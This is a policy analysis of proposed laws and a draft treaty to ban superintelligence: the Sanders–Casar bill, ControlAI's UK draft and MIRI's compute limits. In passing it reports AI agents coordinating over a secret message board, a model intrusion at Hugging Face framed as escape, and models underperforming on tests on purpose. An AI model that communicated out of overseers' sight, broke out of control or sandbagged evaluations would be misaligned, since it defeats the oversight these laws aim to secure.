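The permanent ban covers superintelligence and any system that displays one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and using it inside the company that built it would count as deployment. Covering internal use closes a gap in Tegmark's scheme, which might apply only before sale. But the bans on possession and funding would also reach well beyond the laboratories, to a university that had downloaded a banned model or a venture capital firm that had paid for its training.

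A separate pause would cover advanced AI in general. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations, a threshold GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no end date, though the sponsors call it temporary. If the Senate refused to confirm a secretary, or Congress never funded the staff, the pause could continue for years without a vote to extend it.

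Licensing would follow the pause. Stan reports in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that developers and sellers of advanced AI would have to obtain a charter from the department, submit a plan before developing a system, and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Tegmark's proposed regulator would work in much the same way, but only the department would see a plan before training began. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, says the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department.

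A person who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it or takes away its right to operate.

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know about a substantial risk and ignore it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that a rule triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. The recklessness standard weakens that incentive, because a developer that skipped tests because it suspected what they would show could still be reckless. But honest researchers would also have to worry about prison when they misjudged what a model could do, and some would avoid harmless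 work.

The ban would bind American companies whether or not other countries followed. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

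Sanders urged Donald Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington the week the bill came out. That week Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A mandate to negotiate does little if the president who must carry it out wants the US to get superintelligence first.

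### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The first summary by Sanders and Casar covered any system that could "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities in "a broad range" of areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the introduced bill, as Stan reports it, a system has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Equaling people is no longer enough, nor is beating them in a broad range of domains that falls short of a majority. Even so, "most" is far less than "essentially all" tasks, the wording in the note to the Statement. The bill would ban a system that beat people at 60% of tasks, though few researchers would call it superintelligent.

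Neither version specifies which humans a system should be compared with, whereas Aguirre's definitions do. A model might easily beat a typical adult at contract law and lose to a good contract lawyer.

Counting "domains or tasks" is also difficult because the two counts can give different results. Suppose a test has 100 tasks in mathematics, 100 in programming and 400 in office work. A system that beats people at all the mathematics and programming tasks and 80 of the office tasks has beaten them in two of the three domains, but at only 280 of the 600 tasks, or 47%. A prosecutor would count domains, but the defence might well win by counting tasks, because American courts traditionally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

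Without a phrase like "can easily be modified", which appears in the first summary, a developer could argue that a model which usually refuses to do something doesn't have the ability to do it. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability is often still there, and OpenAI had switched off its model's safeguards before the Hugging Face incident. The phrase also means someone has to decide what counts as easy, because an engineer at the company that built the model can make changes in an afternoon that nobody outside could make at all.

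The second part of each definition covers systems by the harm they could do, rather than by how they compare with people. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, it covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by bringing down the US government or "undermining" it. The introduced version adds the destruction of humanity. This part is valuable because a system can be dangerous without being good at most things. A program that was superhuman only at breaking into computers might disable a country's power grid and banks, even if it were worse than a child at most other tasks.

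Whether a system could disempower humanity is also very hard to test, because no laboratory can let one try. The answer also depends on where the system is. A model that can do almost nothing on a sealed computer might do a lot with money and access to cloud computing, which is why Bengio and colleagues treat abilities and opportunity as separate conditions. The reference to "undermining" the government adds another difficulty, because a lawyer could argue that it covers a model that writes very persuasive propaganda.

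### The precursor traits

In practice, the precursor traits would matter more than either definition. Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, but Reason interprets the bill as making a system illegal if it has any one of the six traits.

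There is a good argument for starting early, while a mistake is still survivable. The automation of AI research is a sensible place to stop, because Tegmark and many others expect runaway improvement in AI to begin there.

The case for some of the other traits is weaker. Poker programs have beaten professionals since 2017, partly by bluffing, and nobody thinks they might take over the world. Read literally, the trait of modifying its own functions could cover a spam filter that retrains itself on new mail. Drafters could exclude such systems, for example by limiting the traits to general-purpose models. Helping to design a biological weapon is dangerous mostly because a person could misuse the model, which has little to do with superintelligence. Congress could address that with a targeted rule, such as the DNA screening that Ball supports.

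The traits also fit badly with the rest of the bill. If the leading models already display one of them, those models are permanently illegal, and the pause and the charters have little left to regulate. The sponsors may intend for developers to remove the forbidden abilities under the department's supervision and then apply for approval. That would be difficult for some abilities. A model finds a flaw in software in much the same way whether its user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it, so a model that could not hack would probably be a worse programmer.

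### Testing the definitions on three systems

The table applies the two definitions and the precursor traits to a narrow scientific tool, the best public models of late 2026, and an imagined system that does all of a laboratory's AI research.

| System | First summary | Introduced definition | Precursor traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Not caught | Not caught | Doubtful |
| Best public models of late 2026 | Probably caught | Doubtful | Probably caught |
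| A future system that does all AI research | Probably caught | Doubtful | Caught |

AlphaFold is the easy case under both definitions. It is superhuman in only one domain, cannot plan, and was trained with far less computing power than the pause's threshold. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has spoken enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors evidently want tools like this to stay legal. The only doubt is about the weapons trait, because knowing a protein's shape would help someone design a toxin. A cautious lawyer at a drug company would want the bill to state how much help it allows.

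**Today's best models** are harder to classify. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported shows that, in at least part of mathematics, AI can now help to do what no person had managed. The best models can also write software and answer questions about law, medicine and history better than most people could. They seem to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains, so they would probably be illegal under the first summary.

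Whether today's models meet the definition in the bill as introduced depends on which humans they are compared with. They would outperform a typical adult in most academic subjects, but in Epoch AI's tests of office work the leading models still fell short of skilled staff. If "human cognitive performance" means the performance of people who are good at the job, today's models probably do not exceed it in most domains, though they might within a year or two.

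The bill's precursor traits could cover current models without any such comparison. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. If the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already built.

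A court would consider evidence beyond a press release. A developer could cite METR's doubts about full automation and argue that its models automate only parts of AI research. The phrase "greatly accelerate" poses a greater legal risk to the developer, because in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

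As a rough guide, if the old rate is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the rate without AI would be below 1.5. AI would then have sped up progress by at least a third (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33) and at most doubled it. A speed-up of a third is substantial, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is great. It would be much harder to deny that a doubling is great.

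The imagined research system shows why the sponsors included the precursor traits. It designs new models, runs the experiments and writes the code without human help, but is mediocre at law, medicine and negotiation. It would probably satisfy the first summary, because AI research draws on mathematics, programming, statistics and planning. It might not satisfy the introduced definition, because those are not most domains. Yet it may be the most dangerous of the three systems, because it could build something that does exceed people at everything. Like Ball's machine that has solved mathematics, it could be lawful under a definition that counts domains, but the first precursor trait would cover it.

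**Who would decide?** There would be no department in the first months, so federal prosecutors, judges and juries would presumably have to apply the definitions themselves. Later, the department could issue rules with advice from its experts, but judges would not have to accept its reading of an unclear statute, even a reasonable one. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright* in 2024. A developer facing 20 years in prison would certainly argue for a different reading. The bill would be more predictable if Congress named a test or expressly gave the department the power to choose one.

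### Two attempts at a sharper line

Aguirre proposes to draw the line at full AGI, defined as a system that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", where autonomy means pursuing goals and taking actions with little human supervision. Systems with only one or two of the three properties would get lighter treatment. This has an advantage over the Sanders–Casar definitions, because developers can see how to stay within the law. They can build a highly intelligent specialist like AlphaFold, or a broadly knowledgeable assistant that leaves the decisions to people.

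When Aguirre published the proposal in 2025, it separated existing chatbots fairly cleanly from the systems Aguirre feared, because chatbots were general and increasingly intelligent but did little by themselves. The distinction is less clear now, since the OpenAI agents that coordinated over a secret message board did not wait for a person to approve each step. A user can also turn an assistant into an agent without changing the model, by writing a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it as new instructions. A law based on Aguirre's test would therefore have to cover how people run a model as well as how a company trains it.

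The test could also miss the imagined research system, which is autonomous and intelligent but might not be general enough. Requiring all three properties bans fewer systems, which is good for developers of useful tools, but Congress would have to define "high" for each property, and each definition would be open to dispute.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a number in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities based on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and hearing. Each is worth 10 points, so a system that matches the adult in every ability scores 100%.

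GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. They could not learn something on Monday and still know it on Friday, as any employee can. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the 57% is not a good measure of current AI.

This approach would appeal to a legislature because it specifies which human to compare systems with, lists the abilities to test, and lets two laboratories check each other's results. However, a fixed threshold would be easy to evade. If the law banned systems that scored 95% or more, a developer could build a system without hearing, which would cap its score at 90%. That system might still be able to run a company or break into a bank.

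A more basic problem is that the score can't identify superintelligence, because a system as capable as a well-educated adult gets 100%, and so would one far beyond all of humanity. The score also doesn't reflect danger very well. The imagined research system might score low because it had poor vision and no hearing, while a pleasant and well-rounded household assistant might score very high. A regulator could use the score to decide which systems to examine more closely, as Heim and Koessler recommend for training compute, but it is a poor basis for sending someone to prison.

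### Support and prospects

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thought that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These people know the technology and have something to lose by speaking up, so their views deserve some weight. But support from several employees doesn't show what most of their colleagues think. Their fears are also a stronger argument for stopping superintelligence in general than for this bill's list of traits.

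Even some campaigners against superintelligence did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Reason, a libertarian magazine, is more hostile, objecting mainly that the bill would punish companies for what their systems could do rather than for harm they have done. The same objection applies to any preventive rule, including a speed limit. Reason's criticism of the drafting is stronger. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, once and does not define it, although this process worries the sponsors most.

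The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and Trump would have to sign it. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican in the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a far less demanding bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely.

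For now, the Sanders–Casar bill is useful mainly as a statement of progressives' position. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that they regard a ban as a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar moved towards a smaller proposal, calling for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the new Congress, and thought that some Republicans might support it. Such a bill could drop the definition of superintelligence, the poker players and the new cabinet department. It would still need to specify how much AI may contribute to AI research, because the leading laboratories already use their models for this every day and a ban on all such help would stop much ordinary programming. When the interviewer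 asked how a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which addresses the question only with the word "greatly".

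## A UK bill that bans the steps towards superintelligence

The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill address a problem that the lawyer Katalina Hernández described a year earlier in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025). Campaigners sometimes define the AI they want to ban by its worst result, as anything that could lead to human extinction. Hernández objected that such a rule cannot apply until the harm has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. When a reader replied that most proposals limit computing power instead, Hernández conceded that the claim was probably too broad, but said she often came across campaigners who used such definitions.

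Hernández wants the law to specify measurable precursors, as she thinks nuclear agreements do. Her examples are nuclear tests of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI she suggested, purely as illustrations, the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive people systematically. She expected that without a precise line and severe penalties, companies would treat a ban the way multinationals treat tax law, staying legal while still doing perhaps 80% of what legislators meant to stop.

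But most of these nuclear figures are not bans. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg and 25 kg as rough estimates of the material needed for one bomb, which help inspectors decide how closely to look. Japan legally owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does forbid most states to make nuclear weapons but doesn't define them. Nuclear law therefore combines a broad prohibition with specific numbers for monitoring. Hernández draws a somewhat different lesson from it.

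One reader of the essay doubted that detailed lists achieve their purpose, citing the US ban on assault weapons. That ban listed models and features, but many of the features were cosmetic, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The reader wanted governments to publish a long list of forbidden activities and also forbid any new way of building a superintelligence. Hernández answered that companies will tell their lawyers to find a way around whatever the text says. Both worries are reasonable, since a list misses whatever its drafters did not think of and a catch-all gives lawyers more to argue about.

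### ControlAI's draft

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill contains both a catch-all provision and lists. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law.

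MPs can introduce such a bill with little more than a title and a statement of purpose. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) quotes the purpose of Sobel's bill, which matches ControlAI's draft. The definition of superintelligence in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, matches the draft almost word for word. The detailed clauses discussed here come from that draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Sobel's final text may differ.

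The draft counts a system as superintelligent if it could do serious harm to British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The US bill instead compares AI with people. Under the UK definition, Ball's machine that has solved mathematics would be legal unless it could defeat one of these authorities, but a system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers might be illegal.

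The definition covers what a system could do, so a court could in principle apply it before any damage occurs, which makes it better than defining AI by extinction. But the ability to defeat an army is as hard to test for as the US bill's criterion, the ability to disempower humanity.

More surprisingly, the system doesn't have to act by itself. Suppose a foreign spy agency used a hacking model to evade British intelligence and shut down the power grid. The model would arguably be a superintelligence under the draft, even though its operators controlled it throughout. Sobel and ControlAI came closer to describing loss of control in an amendment to a different bill. The amendment would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight,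 and upend international stability". A hacking tool controlled by a spy agency would not meet that test. Combining the two definitions would probably produce a better one than either.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft regulates three kinds of precursor and treats each differently.

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would require | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
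| Resource | Computing capacity from AI chips | Suppliers chosen by the Home Secretary record who uses it, how much and why | Civil penalty |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving the skill | A fine for skipping the precautions; life in prison for improving the skill on purpose |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may pursue it | Life in prison |

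The bill would regulate computing power lightly, with no cap. A company could buy as many chips as it liked if its supplier kept proper records. A supplier would have to report any customer it suspected of building superintelligence, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it independently, meaning that any human involvement is nominal, is limited to carrying out the system's directions, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control. This limit is sensible because it covers an agent that breaks into a computer system by itself, but not a chatbot that explains a hacking technique to someone who then does the work.

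The list of skills omits two abilities that Sobel himself attributed to superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons reports that he told MPs such an AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". The ban on automated research deals with self-improvement, but the list includes neither self-replication nor resistance to shutdown. Hernández put replication first among her examples. The Home Secretary could add both by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approved, but it is hard to see why the drafters left this for later.

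### Intent, recklessness and life imprisonment

One of the two ways to commit the main offence is to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or "facilitate" its development. The draft counts any activity designed to materially improve a listed skill as facilitation, so a developer could commit the offence without wanting to build a superintelligence. It is no defence that the developer hoped to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or was mainly researching something else.

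The other way is recklessness. Prosecutors would have to prove that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating a superintelligence, and that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. Since 2003 English courts have generally treated defendants as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. The draft is stricter, because a developer who never thought about the risk could be guilty. That removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant that Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about.

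The first of those two steps would often be automatic, because the court presumes a substantial risk if a developer's work has led to a material improvement in a listed skill. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption. If the developer also ignored the official precautions in a way connected to the risk, that is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

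Hernández asked for thresholds as precise as 8 kg of plutonium, but this clause measures improvement without setting a level of capability. If a start-up's small model went from a 2% success rate on a hacking test to 10%, an expert might well call that fivefold improvement meaningful, even though the model would still be far worse than ones anybody can already use. The presumption might not apply to a leading laboratory whose model went from 90% to 92%, although that model would be much more dangerous. The Home Secretary could publish test scores as evidence of a material improvement, but the draft says they cannot be conclusive.

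An individual could go to prison for life, compared with 20 years under the US bill. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. For a company with a turnover of £50 billion, that is up to £5 billion and then nearly £7 million a day. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, its code and the hardware, unless it needed them as evidence. No board could dismiss these penalties as a cost of doing business, which is what Hernández feared would happen with fines.

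ControlAI's draft would also require ministers to write rules within six months so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidental results, provided they had taken the prescribed precautions. The US bill would benefit from a similar provision. Other parts of the draft need correcting. For example, the penalty for ignoring the precautions applies to an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

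### A security firm that looks for software flaws

A hypothetical firm in Manchester trains a model to find flaws in its clients' software. The clients consent, and the firm helps them fix the flaws. To confirm that a flaw is real, the model writes a small program that exploits it. The model works overnight without supervision.

The hacking skill listed in the draft is the ability to gain "unauthorised access" to computer systems independently. The firm only enters systems whose owners have agreed, but the draft regulates abilities, and the firm's model could enter other systems in the same way. If the new version is much better at this than the last, the firm has deliberately produced a material improvement in a listed skill. On a plain reading, its engineers could face life imprisonment. Their best argument is that they designed the training to improve defence and that breaking in is a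 by-product. That would be hard to maintain if they rewarded the model for exploits that worked.

Even if the argument succeeded, the firm would still face the presumption of substantial risk. It could reply that no reasonable person would expect a small flaw-finding program to lead to superintelligence, and a jury might agree. But the official precautions must include measures to ensure that training does not reward hacking behaviour, which is this firm's product. The draft requires the burden of the precautions to be proportionate to the risk, so the Home Secretary could require less of small models' developers. Deliberate improvement would still count as facilitation under a separate rule.

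Britain already relies on AI to secure its software. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. If the bill passed, the government could keep using existing models, but British companies could not safely train better ones, while attackers abroad still could.

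Supporters can reasonably reply that hacking is probably the most useful skill for an AI trying to escape, as the intrusion at Hugging Face suggests, and that a model has this skill even if its maker's customers are honest. That is a good reason to watch models' hacking ability closely, but a much weaker reason to imprison people who improve it, at least while the same ability is also the best defence against hacking.

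### A laboratory that automates its research

The ban on automated AI research is closer to what the bill's supporters fear most. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a Commons committee part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. It said that how far this would go was highly uncertain, including whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement.

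The draft would make it a crime to pursue automated research in which AI systems act with "material autonomy". An AI system does so if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage.

Under the bill, AI agents at a London laboratory could legally propose 40 experiments overnight for a researcher to read through in the morning and approve 12. It would probably be a crime to let the agents run the experiments, study the results and choose the next 40 overnight. The laboratory would have to slow down at each decision, and its staff would have to know what their agents were doing. Both requirements are useful if the danger is a process that moves faster than people can follow.

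This is a better test than the US bill's "greatly accelerate". An inspector can look for a record of approvals, but to estimate how much AI has accelerated research, they would have to guess how fast people would have gone without it. Casar could also use this test as an answer for the "skinny bill", allowing AI to do any amount of the work as long as a person directs each stage.

The test is easy to evade, though, because the draft does not define a "material stage" or require the approval to be meaningful. A laboratory could pass by having a tired engineer click "approve" 500 times a day. The clause on skills already disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and the drafters could copy those words into the clause on research. Even then, a laboratory with diligent reviewers might legally double the pace of its research, because the rule covers who steers the work and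 sets no limit on its speed.

The clause also covers work unrelated to superintelligence, because it applies to research on AI systems of any size. Hospitals and universities use programs that try thousands of designs for a small neural network and keep the best one. If a hospital used one to improve a model that reads X-rays, the program would choose designs that nobody had approved in advance. A judge might decide that approving the search as a whole was enough, but researchers who could face a life sentence would want that written into the statute. A minimum level of computing power, or an exemption for narrow systems, would fix most of this problem.

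Safety work is harder to exempt. The forbidden activities include testing AI systems and designing methods to evaluate them. Researchers increasingly want AI agents to look for faults in other AI because there are too few people to do it. These agents are most useful when they can invent their own tests. The draft bill also binds the government, so the AI Security Institute could not let its AI agents do this without approval at every stage. A general exemption for safety research would be risky, because a laboratory could describe much of its ordinary work as safety research. An exemption for testing finished models, with no power to change them, would be safer.

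The bill's offences apply if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. Google DeepMind is based in London, so it could be liable even if it trained its models in another country. But it could move the research to California, because work carried out wholly outside the UK is lawful under the draft. Most leading laboratories are American or Chinese. On its own, the bill could more easily push the development of superintelligence abroad than prevent it. ControlAI proposes a treaty to address this, and the draft would require the government to seek one and to hold an international meeting of ministers every six months.

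### What the Chemical Weapons Convention does differently

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also had to ban something dangerous without banning the industry around it. It combines a general prohibition with lists that serve a different purpose.

The general prohibition depends on purpose. Any toxic chemical, and any ingredient used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and a water company may keep it, but an army that fills a shell with it breaks the treaty. The prohibition also covers poisons that the drafters had never heard of. Novichok nerve agents were not listed when attackers used one in Salisbury in 2018, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Governments added them to the lists the following year.

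The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Chemicals with almost no peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, are tightly limited, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics, so a plant has to declare it only when production passes 30 tonnes a year.

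This largely settles the argument between Hernández and her reader. The lists give inspectors something definite to measure, and evading them achieves little because the general prohibition still applies. ControlAI's draft has the same basic structure and uses the convention's term "challenge inspection" for a visit to suspicious premises, but it uses the lists for punishment as well as monitoring. If the draft treated hacking ability as the convention treats phosgene, the Manchester firm would declare its model and accept inspections, and its engineers would have no reason to fear prison.

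The convention's test of purpose would be harder to borrow. It works because people who make chemical weapons intend to, but a developer with good motives could cause a loss of control by accident. ControlAI was therefore right not to let good intentions excuse building a superintelligence.

The requirement that quantities fit the purpose is more promising. A regulator could check whether a system's abilities exceed what its stated purpose needs. The Manchester firm's model has to break into software, but it does not need to move money or manipulate people, and if it could do all three, the firm would have to explain why. This check would work well for specialised systems but would be much less useful for general models, whose makers can truthfully say their purpose is to help with almost everything.

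AI skills are harder to measure than a chemical such as phosgene, which a chemist can weigh. Any list of AI skills depends on tests, and a model might perform badly on purpose or improve after the test when someone gives it better tools. This is a reason for the law to use such a list to require inspections before using it to impose prison sentences.

### The government prefers narrower measures

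Parliament had been discussing superintelligence for months before Sobel's bill. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt urged the government to take an international lead. He cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hunt thought the government should take Hassabis at his word. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, agreed that there was real danger ahead. Such a conditional offer is easy to make, but a government that wants a treaty can use it in negotiations.

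Fortune (2026) reported that by the summer more than 125 lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat. Fewer lawmakers asked for the ban. Stan reports that just over 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter on 11 September asking Burnham to support Sobel's bill. They also wanted him to pursue a treaty when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

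The government refused to back the bill, telling reporters that it was not the "right approach". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found the government open to narrower measures on national security. Bills from backbenchers seldom become law without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. Sobel argued that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". The bill's next debate was due on 13 November. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was to open what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber. This suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on 13 November.

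The government's position has changed. While still a junior technology minister, Narayan told MPs that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief), which is a policy of targeted rules. By 23 September, Narayan (2026) had written to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

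On 12 October, Narayan announced that ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water. The changes would address loss of control over AI as well as cyber attacks, and might include a system for reporting near misses. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Near-miss reports would let regulators learn from AI failures before one becomes a catastrophe, which would help with a problem that divided Ball and Tegmark.

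A government amendment followed on 19 October, and detailed rules and consultation will come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment appears to be the clause that Smith (2026) criticised that week in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith reports that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused. A developer could come within the law as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

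Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain depends on foreign models, which their makers might withhold. Smith cites research showing that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those shares are modest, but a delay could matter a great deal if the model could have found flaws in a hospital's software.

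The clause covers American companies that Sobel's bill would miss, because it depends on who uses a model in Britain, wherever it was built. For the same reason, the clause may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report published on 18 November, lists controls on training and internal deployment, and a "power to stop", among the gaps in British law. A regulator with that power could halt the London laboratory's overnight experiments if they became dangerous, without first proving that its researchers had committed a crime.

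## Limits on computing power in a draft treaty and a data centre moratorium

The Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's draft both call for an international agreement, because a ban in one country does not bind the others. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades.

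The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition matters very little, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors can therefore count operations and chips rather than judge what a system could do.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
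|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips worth more than 16 H100s together or networked | Only at a declared site open to inspectors |

The H100 is an AI chip designed by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect many universities and small companies but almost no hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and move them to declared sites. Owners could keep using their chips remotely.

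The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A start-up with an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the monitored range, which begins at 10^22 FLOP, in a week. It would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins.

The draft's rules for the middle range, which it calls "monitored", amount to a licensing regime. A developer would have to hand over its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. A French company that wanted to train a fairly small model would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. This is close to the cartel of governments that Ball feared. The drafters answer, as other supporters of a ban do, that a race could also end in a monopoly, with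 perhaps one to ten people in charge of superintelligence.

### Why the limit is so low

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be nowhere near superintelligent. Like Heim and Koessler, the draft treaty uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, but nobody knows how much of it would produce a dangerous system. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, one of the treaty's four authors, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog and thinks the sensible thing is to brake now.

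Stopping early also makes the treaty easier to enforce. While no dangerous model exists, inspectors only have to check that nobody is training bigger models, and companies can keep running the ones they have. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors also have to monitor how people use it, which is much more intrusive.

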